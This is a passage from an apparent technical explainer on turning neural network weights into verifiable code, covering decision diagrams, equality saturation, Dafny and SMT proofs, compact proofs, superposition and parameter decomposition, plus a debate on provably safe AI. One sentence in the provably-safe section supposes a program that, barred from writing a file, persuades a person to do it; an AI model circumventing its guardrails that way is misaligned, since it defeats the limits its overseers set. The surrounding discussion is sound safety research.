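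*BDD4BNN* (2021) uses binary decision diagrams to analyse binarised neural networks. It cites Bryant's result that these diagrams can serve as a canonical form. Once the order of the inputs is fixed and all duplicates are merged, each function has exactly one diagram. Two programs are therefore equivalent if and only if their diagrams are identical.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to networks with binary inputs, step activation functions and any real-valued weights. The method turns each neuron into a diagram, connects the diagrams as in the network, and compiles the result into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact type of diagram that can branch on several inputs at once.

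The diagram for one neuron keeps track of the weighted sum so far. If two paths reach the same sum after the same number of inputs, they can join. When the weights are integers, there are few possible sums, and the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to

$$n \times \left(|T| + \sum_i |w_i|\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, $T$ is the threshold and the $w_i$ are the weights. Every extra decimal digit in the weights makes the part in brackets about ten times as large. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 16 × 16 pixels. One digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy and two gave 98.6%. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

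They also compiled complete image networks into exact diagrams, without rounding the weights. These networks were small, with two convolutional layers and one output each. They trained each network with sigmoids and then replaced the sigmoids with step functions, so the diagram describes the step-function version.

| Network | Accuracy | Nodes in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 |
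| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 |

Nobody would call a diagram with 5,900 nodes readable. Its advantage is that a computer can use it to answer questions that would otherwise mean checking $2^{256}$ images:

- Which pixels does the network ignore? Most were at the edges, but there was also a block near the middle, because the output didn't depend on the part of the network that read those pixels.
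- Which pixels can push the answer in only one direction? Most of them could.
- Which pixels are enough to settle the answer? For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough. Shi and colleagues could then draw a 1 with the other pixels, and the network still answered 0.
- How many pixels have to change before the answer does? Over all possible images, the average was 11.77 for the first of the 1-or-2 networks and 3.62 for the second.

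The last comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because nearly all of the $2^{256}$ images look like random noise. On the test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61. Even so, the two networks had similar accuracy but differed considerably in how easily changing a few pixels could change their output.

Compiling even a single neuron is NP-hard, so there is no reason to expect compilation to work for large networks with precise weights. Researchers have kept looking for better constructions. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), for example, builds binary decision diagrams for neurons with step activation functions to verify networks made of them.

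### Algebra and equality saturation

Programs that calculate with numbers need other tools. A computer algebra system such as SymPy, a Python library, applies rules like $x(y+z) = xy + xz$ and combines similar terms. The order in which it applies the rules can matter. Take the expression

$$x(y+z) - xy.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $xy + xz - xy$, and two of the terms cancel to leave $xz$. But multiplying out makes the expression longer at first, so a simplifier that accepts only steps that shorten it would never reach $xz$.

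Equality saturation avoids the choice by keeping every version. It applies all the rules in parallel and stores the equivalent expressions in a compact structure called an equality graph, or e-graph (*Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs*, 2025). When no rule adds anything new, it extracts the best version according to a cost function, such as the version with the fewest symbols.

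The graph is compact because it groups equal expressions, and larger expressions refer to the groups. In the example, $x(y+z)$ and $xy + xz$ belong to the same group. The subtraction refers to that group, so the graph stores the subtraction once for both versions. The graph can still become very large, since a long sum has a huge number of orderings. The software often stops at a size limit before it has found every equal expression.

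This is useful in symbolic regression because the search often returns formulas with more constants than they need. For example, $2.5 \times (0.4x)$ has two constants where one would do. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes earlier research that found this problem, to varying degrees, in all the popular tools it tested. Simplifying the formulas with SymPy sometimes increased the number of constants, whereas equality saturation removed almost all the redundant ones. The extra constants can also make it harder for the search to find an accurate formula. Newer methods therefore use e-graphs during the search to avoid trying equivalent versions of the same formula.

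### When simplification needs rounding

The Discrete Transformer's program for the parity of the last two bits shows where algebra stops helping. Let $x$ be the current bit and $y$ the previous one. Two attention heads both fetch $y$, and the rest of the program is

```
V3 = (y - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*x + 0.10*y + 0.07*y
```

If we substitute the first line into the second and multiply out, the eight constants become four:

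$$0.990x + 0.990y - 1.999xy + 0.006.$$

Each step so far has been exact. *Weights to Code* gives the simplified expression as

$$x + y - 2xy,$$

which is exactly the parity of two bits. To get there, we have to replace 0.990 with 1, 1.999 with 2, and 0.006 with 0. No rule of algebra allows that. It is a hypothesis that the network approximates a formula with whole-number coefficients.

The hypothesis is very well supported for bits. *Weights to Code* prints the constants rounded to two decimals but reports an error of about 0.000001 for the original program. The outputs for the four possible pairs of bits determine all four coefficients, so the unrounded coefficients must be within a few millionths of 1, 1, −2 and 0. The 0.990s therefore almost certainly come from the printing.

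For other numbers, we have no such evidence. Symbolic regression fitted the formula only to inputs that were bits, and several formulas give the right answers for those:

| Formula | All four pairs of bits | x = 0.5, y = 0.5 | x = 2, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x + y - 2xy$ | correct | 0.5 | 2 |
| $(x-y)^2$ | correct | 0 | 4 |
| absolute value of $x-y$ | correct | 0 | 2 |

The network may not follow any of these formulas outside the four cases. If its sub-network uses ReLU, its output is made up of linear pieces, so it can't equal the product $xy$ over a range of real numbers. An accurate description would be "computes $x + y - 2xy$ when $x$ and $y$ are bits".

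### Names

Simplification can make `a XOR (b AND c)` as short as possible, but it can't reveal that `a` is a running answer and that `b` and `c` come from two lists, because its rules work the same way whatever the variables stand for. In the binary adder, MIPS named a variable `b`, and Michaud and colleagues identified it as the carry themselves.

It can also be unclear which variables there are to name. González compared the rules extracted from a network before and after retraining it to have fewer connections and more clear-cut activations. Both sets of rules simplify to the same formula for the whole network:

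```
(K AND Q AND T)
OR (NOT K AND NOT M AND NOT P AND R AND NOT T)
```

Before retraining, one condition in the first hidden layer was an OR of five ANDs that matched no obvious concept. After retraining, each condition in that layer, such as `Q AND K`, depended on only one or two inputs. Neither version appears in the final formula, because simplifying it removes the intermediate steps.

A person or a language model can suggest names, using information outside the formula, such as what the inputs represent. A good name is specific enough to check. For example, if `b` is the carry, it should be 1 after exactly those steps where at least two of three bits (the two input bits and the old carry) were 1.

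## What can theorem provers establish about an extracted program?

The statement that `b` is the carry is about every step of every addition, and test runs can't cover them all. A theorem prover can cover them because it analyzes the program's text instead of running examples. For an extracted program, both correctness and equivalence are worth proving. Correctness means that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what its output should be. Equivalence means that the program gives the same outputs as the network it came from. A proof of correctness applies to the network only if the program is equivalent to it.

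### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A specification has a precondition, which states what the program may assume about its input, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. If the program contains a loop, the proof also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. Without one, the prover would have to follow the loop pass by pass, which cannot cover lists of every length.

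The MIPS program for a running total, condensed, is a simple example:

```
a = 884
for x in s:
    a = a - x
    y = 884 - a
```

For the inputs 5, 3 and 10, `a` goes from 884 to 879, 876 and 866, and the outputs are 5, 8 and 18. The precondition is that every input is an integer. The postcondition is that each output equals the sum of the inputs so far, which we can call $T$. The invariant is

$$a = 884 - T.$$

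Before the loop starts, $T$ is 0 and `a` is 884, so the invariant holds. If it holds before a pass, then subtracting the next input $x$ gives

$$a - x = (884 - T) - x = 884 - (T + x).$$

The new sum is $T + x$, so the invariant still holds after the pass. The output is $884 - a$, which equals $T$ by the invariant. This argument covers every list of integers, however long, and would work with any other number in place of 884.

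The proof doesn't mention the network, which computes with decimals. The test loss that Michaud and colleagues report for this network corresponds to a typical error of about 0.00035 per output, so rounding nearly always gives the right answer on the tested lists. But suppose a network multiplied its state by 0.999 at every step instead of by 1. MIPS would round the 0.999 to 1, so it could extract the same program, and the same proof would apply. Given ten 1s, this network reaches 9.955, which rounds to the correct answer, but given a hundred 1s it reaches 95.2, which rounds to 95 instead of 100.

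### The Dafny proof of the adder

Michaud and colleagues wrote their proof about the adder in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic theorem prover. They translated the 11-line Python program into Dafny, wrote a specification, and added invariants for Dafny to check. The annotated Dafny version has 113 lines.

The key invariant describes the current carry in terms of the previous step's input bits and output bit, because the program overwrites the old carry at each step. According to this invariant, the carry is 1 if at least one of the two input bits was 1, unless exactly one of them was 1 and the output was also 1. The exception is right because a single 1 gives an output of 1 only when no carry came in, which leaves nothing to carry out. Somebody had to come up with this invariant before Dafny could check it. Michaud and colleagues say that such manual work should ideally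 be fully automated.

The precondition is that both inputs are ten bits long. The postcondition is that the output equals the result of Dafny's own ten-bit addition, which discards any carry beyond the tenth bit. For 1,023 + 1, the program and Dafny both give 0. The program is correct by this specification, but not for a user who expected 1,024.

A computer can test all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers in under a minute, so here the proof adds little to exhaustive testing. The postcondition covers only ten-bit numbers, although Max Tegmark, one of the researchers behind MIPS, describes the result in the talk *Provably Safe AI* as a proof for "any numbers whatsoever". The invariant for the carry doesn't depend on the length of the numbers, so it should be possible to extend the proof once someone writes a more general specification.

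### Comparing the program with the network

Agreement on a sample, such as the match accuracy of the decompiled transformers, is the weakest evidence for equivalence, because even a program that matches the network on every sampled input may differ from it on others.

If there are few enough inputs, exhaustive testing can establish that an extracted program matches the network. For those inputs, it is as conclusive as a proof, and it tests the network as it actually runs, including rounding errors.

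An SMT solver can cover a set of inputs without trying each one. We describe the network and the program as formulas, add the condition that their outputs differ, and have the solver look for values that make everything true. Take this one-neuron network and a program that might describe it:

```
network:  z = x1 + x2 - 1
          y = z if z > 0 else 0
program:  p = min(x1, x2)
```

If `x1` and `x2` must be 0 or 1, the solver proves that `y` and `p` are always equal. If they can be any numbers from 0 to 1, the solver can return the counterexample `x1 = x2 = 0.5`, for which the network gives 0 and the program gives 0.5. A claim of equivalence must therefore specify the set of allowed inputs, or domain.

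The solver's proof applies to the formulas, which usually treat the weights as exact numbers and ignore the computer's rounding. For sequences, the formulas grow with the length of the input, so the domain needs a maximum length. A proof for every length needs an invariant for the network itself, such as its state always staying within 0.4 of the right integer. The network with the weight 0.999 has no such invariant, because its errors grow with the length of the list. A network whose neurons act as switches could have one, because each step can restore the exact values.

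Some methods avoid the comparison by making the translation exact. For example, Shi and colleagues compile step-function networks into decision diagrams that are equivalent by construction.

None of these comparisons shows that the program uses the same steps as the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for when a description counts as an interpretation of the network's internal computation. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a method for approximating what a program does.

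### Solver checks on transformer circuits

In January 2026, Neel Somani, an independent researcher, announced *Symbolic Circuit Distillation*, a tool for checking equivalence. It starts from small circuits in the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained. It trains a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to copy the circuit exactly on all short sequences from a small vocabulary. It then builds candidate programs from templates such as counters, toggles and small state machines, and uses an SMT solver to compare each candidate with the surrogate.

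In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), the solver proved that a short program for a bracket-counting circuit was equivalent to the surrogate on the whole domain. For a quote-closing circuit, the program agreed with the circuit on every example used to select the program, but the solver found a counterexample. Given the three tokens `!`, `"` and `!`, the program output a double quote and the circuit output a single one. The double quote looks like the right answer for the task, but the program does not describe the circuit correctly.

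Somani could have found this without a solver. Checking the surrogate against the circuit on every input requires the circuit's answer for each one, so he could have compared the program with those answers directly. A solver is necessary when the domain is infinite or too large to list.

Ordinary transformers are much harder to check because attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. SMT solvers handle sums and comparisons well but have trouble with products of unknowns. Somani tried to find small circuits for closing quotes and brackets in a model about the size of GPT-2. In each round, he chose the circuits using one set of prompts and tested them once on new prompts.

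| Prompts used to choose the circuits | Quote circuit on new prompts | Bracket circuit on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The first bracket circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to choose it, but its agreement on that sample was misleading. The last circuit is perfect only because it includes all 144 of the model's attention heads.

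To make the model easier to verify, Somani then replaced an attention head with a short program that selects positions by their tokens, so the circuit no longer multiplies queries by keys. He had already removed the model's layer normalisation, which raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.0087. After he adjusted the weights into and out of the replaced head, the quote circuit had just three connections. He verified that it chooses the right quote on all 1,280 prompts from the last round, and that removing any one connection makes it fail on half of them.

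A computer could establish both results by running the circuit. The more interesting proof covers infinitely many cases. It shows that the choice of quote stays the same if every number in the circuit's final activations changes by up to 0.01. The choice between two tokens depends on the difference between their scores, and each score is a weighted sum of the final activations. If $m$ is the lead of the winning token, and $u$ and $v$ are the two lists of weights, the choice is safe as long as no activation changes by as much as

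$$\frac{m}{\sum_i |u_i - v_i|}.$$

For example, this limit is 0.02 when the lead is 3 and the total difference in weights is 150. In the verified circuit, the smallest limit for any prompt was about 0.015.

The result applies to the modified model, not the one Somani started with. It also doesn't show that the model needs the circuit. Before he installed any program, Somani switched off two attention heads he had found in the quote circuit, and the model still chose the right quote on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Other parts of the model evidently do the same job, and a proof about the circuit doesn't cover them.

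### Verifiers that work directly on the weights

A verifier can also check a property of a network without any extracted program. Consider a network with two ReLU neurons:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The program computes XOR on bits. Suppose we want to prove that $y \le 1$ whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1.

Bound propagation computes the possible range of each value, layer by layer. Each difference is between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, and the sum of the two outputs is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but doesn't prove the property, because the method treats the two neurons separately and doesn't account for the fact that they can't both be positive.

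Splitting the inputs into two cases recovers the bound $y \le 1$. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0 and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2$ is larger, the first neuron outputs 0 and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. Each case is easy to check because the network is linear within it.

The number of cases can double with every ReLU neuron. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and others published in 2017, reduces the work by splitting a neuron into cases only when necessary. Its main test was a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons and so up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of cases. One property it checked was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit.

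Bounds can greatly reduce the number of splits. For example, if a neuron's total is always between 0.3 and 2, the neuron is always on and needs no split. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on both the size of the network and how many neurons can be either on or off within the domain. A large network may be easier to verify for tiny changes to one image than a small network is for all possible images.

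*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that compares verifiers. Eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams had to choose their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test cases, and the tools ran on hardware of equal cost.

These proofs don't make a network more readable. In the two-neuron example, a person can learn from the two cases that the network computes the distance between its inputs, but the proof for a larger network may list thousands of cases, each with its own bounds. A reader of that proof learns that the property holds but not how the network works. The user also has to think of the property first, so a verifier won't reveal a rule that nobody thought to ask about.

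Verifiers can still help with extraction. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* presents algorithms that use them to find circuits with guarantees, one of which is that the circuit agrees with the whole model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Somani's proof does not establish such agreement.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof can be much shorter if somebody understands how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, applies this idea to small transformers that find the largest number in a list. The aim is to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain percentage. A post under the same title describes two extremes. The longest proof, by brute force, runs the network on every input and gives its exact accuracy. The shortest shows only that accuracy is between 0% and 100%.

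An explanation makes it possible to find something in between. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, brute force takes 16,777,216 runs. The explanation is that an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The answer then depends mainly on the largest number, its strongest competitor, and the number at the position where the network answers. These have at most 262,144 combinations. For each one, the proof uses the worst case for the rest of the list and checks whether the network still outputs the largest number. If it does, the network is correct on every list with that combination, and if it doesn't, the proof counts all of those lists as wrong.

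The shorter proof can therefore give a bound below the true accuracy, because it counts some lists as wrong that the model gets right. A bad explanation lowers the bound further. If the head doesn't prefer larger numbers, the worst case will fail for most combinations, and the bound will be close to useless. This gives a way to score explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which a program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a bound. The tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

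Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Writing shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They call the evidence preliminary. The networks had one attention layer and no MLPs, and the team couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the head copies. The proofs also led to no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

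The main obstacle to short proofs was noise in the weights. An explanation covers the regular pattern in a weight matrix but leaves out many small deviations. Suppose 100 such deviations each change a score by 0.1, up or down at random. They mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total of 10, unless it examines the deviations one by one, which would make it long. If the right answer leads by 3, the network is almost always right, but the short proof fails. Gross and colleagues found that these errors compound as they pass through the network. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which would give up certainty to get a useful number.

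### Proof as a route to safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to provably satisfy requirements that humans specify, and that no other path guarantees safety. Even if nobody understands a system, they say, people can require it to supply a proof that an action is safe before taking it.

In his talk, Tegmark describes two ways to get a verified program. A person could write a specification and have a powerful AI system produce both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The proof might be too long for anyone to read, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python. The other way, which he illustrates with the adder, is to train a network, extract what it has learned, and rewrite this in a form that suits verification.

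In the extraction route, the verified program replaces the network, so no one has to prove that the two are equivalent. No one knows whether this could work for anything like a language model. Tegmark predicts that the vast majority of a language model's weights store facts, and that researchers will learn to separate these facts from a small set of algorithms they can prove things about.

A more basic objection is that the properties people care about are hard to specify. Addition has an exact definition that doesn't depend on the program, so we can compare the program with that definition. Nobody has a definition of a handwritten 7 in terms of pixels, and a formula that correctly picked out every 7 would already be a digit classifier. "Does not harm people" is much harder still to specify, since it depends on what happens in the world after the program gives its output.

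Tegmark wants harm such as an engineered pandemic to be impossible according to the laws of physics. A proof of that would need an accurate model of biology. In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. That seems a smaller problem than biology, because new physics rarely changes predictions about everyday events. But even with a perfect theory, a proof would need accurate data about the situation in which the system acts.

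Even if AI automates the search for proofs, somebody still has to decide what to prove, and a prover can't check whether a specification leaves out something important. Tegmark expects AI to revolutionise formal verification, and if he is right, the manual work behind the adder's invariants may soon disappear.

A second reply is to specify limits on a system's actions instead of good outcomes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose precise "guardrails" on what actions can occur. For example, we can state exactly that a program never writes to a certain file. Such limits are useful but incomplete, because a program that can't write to the file may still persuade a person to do it. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety. People who built only verified software, he says, couldn't compete with those who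 built generally capable AI.

Tegmark also makes a weaker demand, that AGI should be illegal without at least quantitative safety bounds. He compares this to the law on medicines, which requires a company to know what percentage of patients will suffer side effects. Drug companies get these figures from trials, not proofs. By that standard, good statistical evidence about a network might be enough, without extracting a program.

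In *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani rejects global proofs that a language model will never produce harmful output, because no existing or foreseeable method can cover the range of possible inputs. He compares the model to a web browser. Nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines use memory safely. He wants similar guarantees for particular mechanisms in a model, each on a stated domain of inputs. This is much more realistic, but the domain has to include the inputs that matter, and users of a language model can type anything. The solver has already found an input, outside the 1,280 prompts, on which his verified quote circuit fails.

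## Why are numeric weights hard to turn into readable code?

Simplifiers and theorem provers work by matching patterns. A rule such as "replace `a AND a` with `a`" applies wherever the pattern occurs, whatever `a` stands for. A neuron in a trained language model looks more like this:

$$0.031h_1 - 0.012h_2 + 0.008h_3 + \cdots - 0.019h_{768} > 0.4$$

Because no variable occurs twice and no weight is exactly 0, no terms cancel or drop out, and algebra can only reorder them.

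Deleting small terms to simplify the code can change what a neuron does, even if each term looks negligible. Suppose a neuron turns on when its total is above 1, and for some input 1,000 terms contribute 0.002 each, for a total of 2. Removing any single term leaves 1.998, so each one looks unnecessary when tested alone. But removing all of them leaves 0, and the neuron turns off.

If we delete a neuron's terms one at a time while it stays on, we can delete 499 of the 1,000. Which 501 remain depends only on the order of deletion, and there are about $2.7 \times 10^{299}$ possible sets. An M-of-N rule, which is true when at least M of its N conditions hold, would avoid choosing among these sets, but it needs equal weights.

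### Arbitrary coordinates

Weights can also be hard to read when there are only a few of them. Take a memory with two cells, `a` and `b`. At each step, `b` takes the old value of `a`, `a` takes the new input, and the output is `b`, which is always the previous input. As a recurrent network, this is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

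where $W$ updates the memory, $V$ brings in the input and $U$ reads the output. The single 1 in $W$ copies the first cell into the second. If we rotate the memory by 30 degrees, and adjust $V$ and $U$ to match, we get

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.433 & -0.25 \\ 0.75 & 0.433 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.866 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.866 \end{pmatrix}.$$

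The two networks behave identically:

| Input | Original cells | Rotated cells | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 0 | 3.464, 2.000 | 0 |
| 7 | 7, 4 | 4.062, 6.964 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 7 | −2.634, 6.562 | 7 |

In the second network, each cell contains a mixture of the input and the previous input. Nothing in training favors the first version, and there are infinitely many others.

Some properties are the same in every version. For example, multiplying either $W$ by itself gives a matrix of zeros, so the memory loses each input after two steps. A reader who thinks to check this can tell that the second $W$ is a copying operation even though it doesn't look like one.

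How much freedom there is depends on the part of the network:

| Part | Changes that leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| ReLU layer | Reordering the neurons; multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number |
| Attention head | Any invertible change of coordinates for the queries, with a matching change for the keys; likewise for the values and the output matrix |
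| Linear recurrence | Any invertible change of coordinates for the hidden state |

Rotating the inputs to a ReLU and rotating its outputs back can change the result, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 90 degrees, it becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So a single ReLU neuron is at least a candidate for a variable in a program, unlike a single entry of a query vector.

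In an attention head, only the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ of the query and key matrices affects the scores. If we replace $W_K$ by $AW_K$ and $W_Q$ by $(A^{-1})^\top W_Q$, the $A$s cancel, so Huang and colleagues read their `select` lines from the product and not from either matrix. Position encodings can reduce this freedom to change the matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model with rotary encoding, which puts a rotation between the two matrices that depends on the distance between the positions. The $A$s then cancel only if $A$ commutes with all these rotations, which generally limits $A$ to rotating and scaling within pairs of coordinates.

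In a small network, these symmetries may account for nearly all the ways the weights can differ without changing the network's outputs. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) recovered a network's roughly 407,000 weights from its outputs alone. The network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons. They trained networks with four times as many neurons to imitate it, then merged the duplicate neurons. When they used the 60,000 original training images as queries, the imitation closely matched the original network's outputs on those images, but the recovered weights were wrong. With 180,000 queries, including copies of the images with specially designed noise, the recovered weights pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the originals.

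The larger imitations also had spare neurons, which could duplicate others or compute something irrelevant. For example, a neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 has the same effect as two copies with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, or 5 and −4. In the second case, each copy looks more important than the original.

### More features than dimensions

Undoing a rotation gives each variable its own coordinate only if there are enough coordinates. In superposition there are not. Suppose a layer has to record whether a photograph contains a dog, a car or a tree, but has only two dimensions. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

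$$\text{dog} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{car} = (-0.5, 0.866), \qquad \text{tree} = (-0.5, -0.866)$$

The layer stores the sum of the arrows for whatever is in the photograph. A later neuron can read a feature by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's arrow and adding up:

| In the photograph | Stored numbers | Dog reading | Car reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
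| Dog | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dog and car | 0.5, 0.866 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a reading above 0.25 counts as "yes", the layer is right for seven of the eight possible combinations. It can't distinguish a photograph with all three from one with none. If photographs with all three are rare, this error adds very little to the training loss.

Storing three features in two numbers makes the layer hard to write as code. The first number is `dog - 0.5*car - 0.5*tree` and the second is `0.866*(car - tree)`, and no short name fits either one. A program with the variables `dog`, `car` and `tree` would be readable, but it would match the network only on photographs that don't contain all three, so it would need that as a precondition.

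In a larger layer, the overlaps are smaller but there are more of them. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036. If 100 other features are active, their overlaps typically add up to about 0.36 in each reading. A program has to leave out these small terms to be readable, but then it no longer reproduces the network faithfully.

Computations can overlap too. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a toy network that fits 64 separate circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. This works because only one circuit is active at a time.

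### Searching for the features

The usual tool for undoing superposition is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and represents each list of activations as a sum of a few of those directions. In the example, a dictionary of three directions could recover the dog, car and tree arrows.

A dictionary of six entries could instead have one for each single feature and one for each pair, such as "dog and car". Every photograph with one or two of the features would then need only one active entry, so this dictionary is better by the usual measure of sparsity. But it is a lookup table, and it no longer has one "dog" entry that is active whenever there is a dog. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives it as one reason such methods don't yet provide a canonical way to divide a model into reusable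 mechanisms.

A dictionary of activations also doesn't describe how the network computes one set of features from another. Transcoders, a related method, replace a whole layer with a sparse imitation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the imitation has a different mathematical form from the original, which makes it hard to relate to the actual weights. A program extracted from a transcoder would therefore describe the transcoder rather than the original layer.

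Parameter decomposition instead divides up the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tested an earlier version on toy models with known mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied an improved version, VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part reads one direction $v$ and writes to one direction $u$, so that for the activations $h$ its contribution is

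$$u\,(v \cdot h).$$

A matrix can be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates how important each part is for each token. The training objective is to make as few parts as possible important, while keeping the model's output the same when the unimportant parts are wholly or partly switched off. The output must stay the same whichever combination of unimportant parts is switched off, including those an adversary picks to change the output most.

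The last requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the six-entry dictionary were made of weights, and the photograph contained a dog and a car. Only the "dog and car" entry would count as important, but the method may leave the "dog" and "car" entries on too, and the layer would then count the dog and the car twice. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD eight times as many parts, the number it used stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the size of their dictionary.

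Many of the parts have a clear meaning. In one attention layer, a part of the key matrix responds to "it" and a part of the query matrix responds to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. One head does this most strongly, so a researcher who studied heads separately would probably credit that head. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended to them heavily.

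The parts are still far from a program. An average of 205 are active for each token, and a neural network is needed to determine which. Leaving out the rest raises the model's loss (prediction error) from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues compare this with a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, for which the corresponding figure was 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though percentages for such different models are hard to compare. VPD also needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same loss, but this advantage disappeared when both had the same training objectives.

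The adversarial tests show that small terms also matter together in a real network. An adversary searched for the most damaging way to switch off parts that VPD had marked as unimportant. The table gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from the original model's and is 0 if they don't change.

| Steps of the adversary's search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
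| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of at most about 11, so after 160 steps the model does much worse than guessing. Random combinations of the same parts raise the loss only to 2.84. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't be completely robust to such attacks. Even so, "unimportant" here describes each part under typical conditions, so it isn't safe to assume that any combination of unimportant parts can be deleted.

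### Small errors, different programs

After finding the variables, an extraction method still has to round them, and a small error can change the structure of the result. Lowering one weight from 1 to 0.9 was enough to change the logical rule for a step neuron. The Jordan form, which MIPS uses to separate the dimensions of a hidden state, has a similar weakness. Take a memory that updates its two cells with

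$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ \delta & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0, the matrix is already in Jordan form and translates into

```
next_a = b
next_b = 0
```

Suppose training leaves a small error, so that $\delta$ is 0.0001. The exact Jordan form now gives a different program:

```
next_p = 0.01*p
next_q = -0.01*q
```

The first program copies a value from one cell to the other. The second has two variables that never interact and shrink by a factor of 100 at each step. Each is right for its own network, and the two networks behave almost identically. The new variables are also strange mixtures of the old ones:

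$$p = 0.5a + 50b, \qquad q = 0.5a - 50b$$

This gets worse as the error shrinks, so the form is least stable when the network is almost perfect. If $\delta$ is 0.00000001, the 50s become 5,000s.

Michaud and colleagues handle this with a threshold of 0.7, which is large compared with the weights in the example. MIPS treats the 0.0001 as zero when it chooses the form, so it keeps the copying version and later rounds the 0.0001 to 0. With a threshold this large, MIPS can also treat real differences as errors. Grouping values by closeness doesn't always give clear groups either, since 0.5 is within 0.7 of both 0 and 1, but 0 and 1 are not within 0.7 of each other. MIPS checks for such cases, but no calculation on the matrix alone can determine whether a small number is a mistake or part of the algorithm.

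### The order of addition

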